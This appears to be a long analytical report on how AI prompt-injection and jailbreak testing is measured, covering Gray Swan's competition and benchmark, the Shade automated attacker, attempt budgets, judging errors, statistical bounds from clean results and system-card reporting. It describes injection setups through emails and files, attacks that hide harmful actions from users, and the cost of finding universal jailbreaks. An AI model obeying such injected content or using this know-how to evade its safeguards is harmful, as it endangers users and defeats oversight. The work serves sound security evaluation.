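Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, held a three-week public competition in prompt injection with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

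Under the threat model, entrants controlled part of one outside source that the model would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, which a real attacker would often have to guess. But they had only one turn, so they could not build on the model's response.

Vulnerability to single-turn attacks could be higher than the success rates Dziemian and colleagues measured, so they go too far in calling their results an upper bound. They do not present the results as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Inside knowledge raised the rates, but the rates average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners, and a patient expert could do much better than the average entrant. Successes also accumulated at a roughly constant pace throughout the competition, so entrants showed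 no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

### Static test sets and adaptive attackers

A static test set is a fixed list of attacks that is easy to rerun and the same for every model. However, Anthropic warns that a static set can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

Gray Swan built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with government institutes and AI developers. The benchmark is a static set of attacks from public competitions that worked well across several models. In July 2026, when it had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, Anthropic reported that an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%.

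Gray Swan updates the benchmark as attacks improve. By September it had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic reported attack success rates within 15 attempts of 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The best competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The same Opus 5 model did worse than it had in July, probably in part because the attacks were newer. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were running.

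The origin of the attacks can also bias a static test. Models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on a benchmark built from its attacks, because some of those attacks were designed for them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targeted in the competitions.

For adaptive testing, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In September it also used a stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are Anthropic's results for two models that reason before answering, without safeguards specific to prompt injection:

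| Model | Static benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Original Shade, share of attempts | Stronger Shade, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |

The static benchmark also covers tasks other than coding, so its figures can't be compared directly with the others. The two Shade columns use the same scenarios and number of attempts, and they show how much a result can depend on the attacker's skill. Opus 5 seems much safer than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade but much less safe against the stronger one.

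Anthropic considers the stronger version of Shade a useful stress test, but one that gives the attacker far more leeway than a realistic attack would, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each attempt they make gives the defender another chance to notice them.

The original Shade test is lenient in one respect, because its attacker has not adapted to the model being tested. Gray Swan trains the attacker against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against new ones. Once a model is public, attackers can practise on it directly.

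### Safeguards on or off

Developers need results from tests run without safeguards to improve the model itself. A company that wants to use the finished product needs results from tests run with safeguards, as long as it will have the same ones.

Anthropic's safeguards against prompt injection include probes that inspect material from outside sources before the model acts on it. Anthropic found that the probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The probes make each attempt much less likely to work but do little to stop an attacker who can try 200 times.

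A safeguard against one threat can weaken a system against another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Coding tasks often trigger it. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger version of Shade, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was again on a request handled by Opus 4.8, whereas Opus 5 also failed on requests it answered itself.

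The coding figures for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly reflect Opus 4.8's resistance. They are still the right figures for people who use the product with that classifier, but they are a poor guide to Fable 5.1's own resistance.

### The attempt budget

An attempt budget, *k*, is the number of tries an attacker is allowed before the tester scores a scenario. Suppose there are *m* scenarios and each attempt at scenario *i* has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of success. The per-attempt success rate is the average of these chances:

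$$\text{ASR}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

If attempts at the same scenario are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The success rate within *k* attempts is the average chance that at least one works:

$$\text{ASR}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The defender's success over a budget of *n* attempts is the average chance that the system withstands all of them:

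$$D_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^n = 1-\text{ASR}_n$$

If every scenario were equally hard, with the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the success rate within *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Using this formula to estimate the risk from many attempts, when a developer has published only the rate for one, relies on that assumption.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why that can go wrong. Gray Swan tested the model on an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, also made up of attacks that had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred:

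| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction from 1 − (1 − 0.047)<sup>*k*</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula's prediction is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred, probably because failures are concentrated in some scenarios. Once an attacker has succeeded in a weak scenario, further attempts there add nothing to the rate, and further attempts in a strong scenario rarely work. Whenever the chance of success differs between scenarios, the true average for two or more attempts is lower than the formula predicts.

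Nobody can reliably extrapolate from the three published success rates to a more persistent attacker, because the rates fit two different mixtures of scenarios and are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. In the first mixture, 37% of scenarios never fail and each attempt at the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, which gives rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. In the second, each attempt has a 7.9% chance of success in 59% of scenarios and a 0.1% chance in the rest. With 1,000 attempts, the success rate would still be 63% under the first mixture but would be 85% under the second.

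Tests that publish results by scenario show the concentration directly. In September, Anthropic reported that 100 of Shade's 2,800 attempts (3.57%) succeeded when Opus 5 controlled a computer through its graphical interface without reasoning first. The simple formula predicts that at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed in any given scenario. But all 100 successes were in 4 of the 14 scenarios, where the average success rate was 12.5%.

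Even the more detailed formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An attacker who learns may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so testers need to directly measure success over many attempts.

The most relevant attempt budget depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. If a company closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, someone attempting a jailbreak may get only a handful of tries per account. An attacker can lose much less from a failed prompt injection. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. These thousand attempts would not be independent, because an email that works on the model once may work nearly every time.

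### What counts as success

A tester must define the forbidden result precisely enough for a person or program to recognise it. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and keep the model's final answer from revealing it. Software checked the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Dziemian and colleagues set the pass mark at 7 based on earlier competitions, without tuning it on the new data.

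This definition suits a study of attacks that users would not notice. However, an attack that causes harm can still count as failed because the model mentioned what it had done. A company worried about irreversible actions, such as payments, would want to count those attacks as successful too.

The success rate also depends on which attempts the tester counts. Entrants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

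Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports an attack success rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. The rate is the share of attacks encountered by the model that succeeded, so it does not mean the attacker succeeded in only 1% of environments. Anthropic says even a 1% rate represents meaningful risk.

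Judging errors matter more as the number of attempts per scenario grows. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses and the model never fails. With 100 attempts per scenario, the tester would still report successful attacks in about 9.5% of scenarios. Where possible, testers should use software to check whether the forbidden action happened, and people should review the reported successes that software can't check.

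### Averaging over scenarios

Testers can report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The first measures how often a single try works, and the second measures how widely a persistent attacker could succeed. Recent Anthropic system cards give both for several tests, which is more informative than either alone.

The mix of scenarios affects both measures. Fable 5.1's overall rate of 1.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark combines 4.1% for tasks in a graphical interface, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. With only graphical tasks, the overall rate would have been about four times as high. A company should look for the result closest to its own use, as it would with error rates for different groups of users.

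As with other clusters of related test items, 2,800 attempts at 14 scenarios provide much less information than 2,800 unrelated tests would. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that safeguards for computer use lowered the single-attempt attack success rate against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 14.2% to 9.1%. With 200 attempts, however, the success rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. Those percentages match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the apparent harm from the safeguards could come from a single scenario.

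An average also counts all successful attacks equally unless the tester weights them by severity. In Anthropic's September browser test, staff checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The same success rate would be more worrying if the attacks had exposed medical records.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a particular threat model. A comparison is sound if the probabilities being estimated are comparable and the tests measure them accurately.

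Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2. Their new method had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established one, and they concluded that theirs was more effective. But the new method had 392 tries at each forbidden request, while testers scored the established method on a single response. If each try had only a 1% chance of working, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

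Attack success rates are not comparable when a new method and an older one get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for another. A larger sample would not fix the problem, because the two rates measure different things. The new method may still be better, but showing that would require giving both methods the same number of tries.

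In one study, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most of the model settings tested, while the rate within 49 tries varied much more. Repeating each request unaltered 50 times succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88% on the same model, although the two studies used different judges. Much of the apparent power of a sophisticated attack can therefore come from the number of tries.

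Even with equal budgets, a comparison can mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates would still be 60% and 46% if the judge caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures as successes on the first system, but caught 76% and wrongly flagged 16% on the second. Testers should therefore check the judge separately on each system.

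Some test sets include requests that a model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a published set of supposedly forbidden requests. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. A high attack success rate on such a set is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

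These examples show that the problem is real but not how common it is, since Chouldechova and colleagues chose them to illustrate the argument. The researchers also accept that attacks can help find weaknesses even when no rates are compared.

Gray Swan's benchmark avoids the most obvious of these mistakes by giving every model the same attempt budget, but the models' safeguards may not have been equivalent. Anthropic says that Gray Swan tested Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, and that it understands other companies' models were tested through public services that may include such protections. Extra safeguards would tend to help the competitors, so they are unlikely to explain why Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0% when most competitors were above 24%. Smaller differences call for more caution because unequal safeguards could account for them.

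Tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's updated August 2026 results for the three GPT-5.6 models showed average success rates for indirect prompt injection of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In July, Anthropic had reported that attacks on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A company looking for the most resistant model would choose Luna based on OpenAI's results and Sol based on Gray Swan's.

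## What can a clean test result prove?

A tester who draws enough ordinary inputs and finds no failures can put an upper bound on the error rate for the population those inputs came from, but failed attacks don't provide a similar bound on how often untried attacks would succeed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of a population of inputs, and a tester draws *n* of them independently. The chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

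$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, of about 3 divided by the number of answers tested. With 3,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.1%, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A bound of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean answers.

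According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also works for subgroups of patients. A subgroup's bound depends on its own sample size. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean answers were in Somali, the bound for Somali speakers would be 5%.

When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question for an AI test is what share of failures the grader catches. A grader that misses half of them doubles the bound to 6/*n*. The answers must also be independent. If the 3,000 inputs were 300 requests in ten wordings each, they could provide as little evidence as 300 inputs, which would raise the bound to 1%.

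Estimating a very low failure rate takes far more data than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a tester would need about 10 million answers to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million. They reduced the number of answers needed by sampling more heavily from inputs that were likely to fail and correcting for the uneven sampling. They tested this on school mathematics problems, made by filling templates with different names and numbers, and needed up to 156 times fewer answers. The method worked because the failures were concentrated in certain inputs. On one template, for example, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. An attacker who noticed that pattern could also exploit it.

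### Six thousand failed attacks

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a file containing a secret, and invited the public to try to extract the secret by email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded, according to software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*.

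The rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, but at best only for emails like the ones people happened to send to this particular assistant. Even that bound is doubtful, because the attempts were not independent. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written when the count stood at 4,000, describes one person who sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant started skipping emails that resembled earlier ones. Around the 500th, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant that receives one malicious email among hundreds of genuine ones would not get that warning.

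Most of the attacks were single emails that did not build on the assistant's earlier replies. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

In Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes. The newer model may be more resistant, but the assistant's suspicion and the attackers' lower skill could also explain the difference.

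Willison sees the result as a sign that developers' efforts have made prompt injection much harder. He still advises against deploying a system in which an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. These views are compatible because the challenge is good evidence that casual attacks on this assistant rarely work, but weak evidence about expert attacks.

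A single successful attempt would have proved that a weakness exists, but six thousand failed attempts cannot rule one out.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

Failed attacks can still lower the estimated probability of a weakness. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur calculates by how much. Kaur sets three conditions for a test to support a claim about deployment. The test must be large enough to detect a difference that matters, its inputs must represent those the system will receive, and good results must carry over to reworded requests with the same meaning. The calculations address the first condition.

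Suppose a model has either an elevated harm rate *p* or an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is less than 1. The likelihood ratio for a clean test of *n* independent prompts is:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

The odds of elevated risk after a clean result are the prior odds multiplied by the probability of a clean result at the higher harm rate, divided by its probability at the lower rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1% and the lower is 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench divides the odds of elevated risk by nearly 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, someone who started at even odds would still put the chance of elevated risk at 44%.

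To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold *τ*, a tester needs:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\!\big[(1-p)/(1-rp)\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

Kaur derives the threshold *τ* from how bad each kind of error would be. If *O* is the prior odds of elevated risk, and deploying an unsafe model would be *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, then *τ* = 1/(*LO*). A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad needs a result that divides the odds by at least 100.

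These are the numbers of clean prompts that Kaur calculates for an acceptable rate of half the elevated one:

| What the clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Gives a model with this harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

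The middle row is the rule of three. If a tester can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the elevated harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can change the odds under a fixed limit on prompts, and proves that rescoring the same results cannot raise it. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

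Kaur also compares a clean test with one that finds a single harmful answer, using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of evidence. The two are equally strong at a harm rate of about:

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}$$

For 520 prompts and a halved harm rate, this threshold is 0.13%. Kaur correctly concludes that above this rate a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure, but the conclusion is easy to misread. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, but both results favour the safer hypothesis, since a model with that rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520. A single failure favours the less safe hypothesis and is still outweighed by a clean test only when the rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the question is whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at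 all, one reproduced example proves that it can, while a clean test is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Adaptive attacks as evidence

The same formula covers adaptive attackers if *p* and *rp* become the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, these chances are 90% and 10%, so one failed campaign divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much. If the chances are 90% and 85%, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. A campaign that succeeds against almost every model is therefore a poor test of which models are safe.

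Each adversarial campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. If an expert sends 100 messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, and finds no failure, counting them as 100 trials greatly overstates what the clean result proves.

To use this method, a developer would have to run the same campaign on a model known to be vulnerable and report how often it succeeds. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never publish the rate. Measuring how often the campaign breaks an acceptably safe model is harder, because someone must first establish that the model is safe. The result also applies only to campaigns of the same kind, and a different attacker may succeed much more or less often.

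### Kaur's audit of current tests

Kaur applied the formulas to eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None is large enough to do the same for a model with a 0.1% harm rate, which would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench.

Comparing two models takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the largest suite, the chance of detecting that fall is 59%.

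The audit takes only the number of items from each suite and assumes the harm rates. One of the eight suites measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur's figures therefore show what suites of these sizes could prove under ideal conditions, not which suite is best.

For the second condition, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another attack benchmark with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This is expected of attacks, and it confirms that a clean result on these benchmarks cannot bound the error rate in ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so we don't know how closely the benchmark prompts resemble them.

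Kaur's preliminary review of nine developers' reports found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can be hard to use. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 listed four flagged prompts out of 328, but the model had answered each prompt five times. The share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful would be closer to what users experience, but readers can't calculate it from these counts.

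### Forecasting rare failures

A small test contains more information than its count of failures. Language models choose their answers partly at random, so a request that got a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability, and uses the highest probabilities in a test to predict the highest among many more requests.

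They convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score often falls along a straight line:

$$\ln \Pr[\psi > t] \approx a\,t + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6. Along a straight line, it shrinks by the same proportion with each further factor of ten, to −4.5 for one request in 10,000 and about −3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests is therefore forecast to have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of eliciting the behavior each time someone sends it.

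Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler curve fitted to all the scores. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. These errors are too large for a precise risk estimate, but the forecasts can indicate a problem even when a test finds no failures.

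In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance of one particular harmful answer, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other answers that give the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

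Angell and colleagues also showed that testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74%. Rewording a request in ways that looked harmless could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to another small model, it raised the estimated risk from zero to 14%.

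They then used estimates for some of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the rest, with good results. Because they divided the rewordings at random, nearly every request would have had versions in both sets, so this tested new wordings more than new requests. The method also requires access to the model's inner workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. A tester keeps the worst tenth of the results, generates similar prompts, and repeats this twice more. The remaining prompts then represent the worst 1 in 1,000 of the original population. With as few as 200 answers, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses. But they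 built their prompts from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. They present the results as a way to compare models, not as rates that users would encounter.

### Forecasts and new kinds of attack

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) notes that the method of Jones and colleagues assumes that the line stays nearly straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. To check these assumptions, Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

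Another of their experiments shows why attacks are especially hard to forecast. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against that model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the scores of the milder prompts does not describe how the model responds to these attacks.

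Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model to fail more predictably, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. However, the training data included the same kinds of attack as the final test, so the result offers little help against new kinds.

Test results forecast failures on ordinary requests better than failures under attack. Tomorrow's requests mostly resemble today's, and the worst of a million requests is often a more extreme version of one in the first thousand. A developer can also refresh the sample from recent traffic. An attacker, however, looks for inputs unlike those in the test. Jones and colleagues therefore assume that the test and deployment requests come from the same population, and they leave out attackers who adapt to the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), adaptive attacks overcame 12 published defences, with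 success rates above 90% against most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

### Effort as evidence

Testers who can't bound the success rate of unknown attacks can report how hard they searched. Suppose a certain kind of search finds jailbreaks at a constant average rate. If it finds none in 300 hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of one per 100 hours, so finding a jailbreak would take at least 100 hours on average. That may deter one person. But if 100 people each searched for an hour at the upper-bound rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would find a jailbreak, which they could share with everyone else.

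Unlike a clean result, a successful attack puts an upper bound on the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

The hours experts need to jailbreak a model are also useful for comparing models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The time needed also depends on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about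 ten minutes for other harmful requests.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It ran the same automated attacks on four models. The estimated cost was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It calls this result "not a certificate of safety". The estimates assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

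A clean result also depends on whether the judge would have recognised a successful attack. In the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people checked a sample of the automated judge's decisions and found that it had missed 21 of 85 harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no harmful answers, so FAR.AI could not measure how many the judge would miss on those models. Testing the judge on harmful answers written in each model's style would partly fill this gap.

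Computing time is harder to interpret than money or expert hours. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before and during the release of GPT-5.6. This shows a serious effort, but the same number of hours could cover many different attacks or only variations of a few. Researchers have nevertheless found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

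## How do current system cards report the three?

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised it three times that month. The card reports its tests in separate sections and usually gives the source of the inputs. Results are harder to compare across sections because the percentages can be shares of responses, messages, queries, attacks, scenarios or tasks, and because OpenAI turned its production safeguards off for some tests and on for others.

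### GPT-6 Astra's main results

These are the main results that OpenAI reports for Astra, with those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in brackets where the card gives them:

| Test and result | Inputs | Averaged over | Safeguards | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts: as good as Sol or better | Hard cases based on real conversations | Responses | Off | Which model handles hard cases better |
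| Under-18 tests: better in all six categories | Hard cases, some of them adversarial | Responses | Under-18 protections on | Progress on OpenAI's rules for teenagers |
| Static jailbreaks: refuses 91.5–98.3% (5.8–59.0%) | Fixed attacks that programs wrote to beat earlier GPT models | Attacks | Off | Resistance to those attacks |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks: better than earlier models | Attackers that adapt during a conversation | Sets of *n* attempts, all of which the model must withstand | Off | How resistance falls as attackers persist |
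| Direct prompt injection: resists 99.99% | Attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | Queries | Not stated | Resistance to one attack of this kind |
| Indirect prompt injection: resists 99.79% (96.23%) | Attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | Queries | Not stated | Resistance to one attack of this kind |
| Gray Swan benchmark: 8.5% attack success (27.0%) | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | Scenarios, with 15 attempts at each | On | How far persistence gets an attacker who uses known attacks |
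| HealthBench Professional: 64.7 points (60.5) | Clinicians' uses of a chatbot | Points for each answer, adjusted for length | Not stated | Quality of answers to clinicians |
| Mental health conversations: better in all three categories | Simulated difficult users | Messages | Not stated | Which model copes better with long, hard conversations |
| Factual errors: substantially fewer | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | Responses | Not stated | Whether known kinds of error are getting rarer |
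| Coding simulation: 34 serious flags (73) | 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff | Tasks | Normal coding setup | Likely behaviour inside OpenAI |

Only the coding simulation estimates how often something happens in real use, but OpenAI describes the result as a signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety outside it, because outside use differs.

The card's section on prohibited content does not include a simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations like the one OpenAI ran for GPT-5.6 Sol. This omission matters because the GPT-5.6 card shows that readers can infer little about ordinary use from results on hard prompts.

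### Challenging prompts and ordinary use

OpenAI introduced its challenging-prompt benchmarks after its older tests became too easy to show much progress. In the July card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided prohibited sexual content on 94.8% of these prompts, a failure rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.07% of turns in the simulation of ordinary use. Both results are for the model without system-level safeguards, so those safeguards cannot explain why the first failure rate is about 75 times the second. At a million turns a day, the difference would be between 52,000 failures and 700.

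The two tests also give opposite results on whether the model improved. The previous model, GPT-5.5, failed on 5.6% of the challenging prompts and 0.05% of simulated turns, so GPT-5.6 Sol looks slightly better on challenging prompts and 40% worse in ordinary use. Either change could be noise, but someone who saw only one result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

No fixed ratio relates the failure rate on hard prompts to the simulated rate. On the same kind of content, the hard-prompt rate was about 112 times the simulated rate for GPT-5.5 and about 74 times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

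An August update adds a comparison with live use. OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT and tested it in long conversations about self-harm with simulated users. The share of acceptable messages was 90.1%, a statistically significant fall from 96.7% for the model it replaced. In online experiments, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm.

Both findings could be right. Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages is as hard as those in the test. A rise of 6.6 percentage points in the failure rate on those messages would add about seven failures per million messages overall. An online experiment could easily miss these failures, though they could be very serious. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy and keep monitoring after launch. That seems right, because the online result doesn't show that the model is safe in the hardest conversations.

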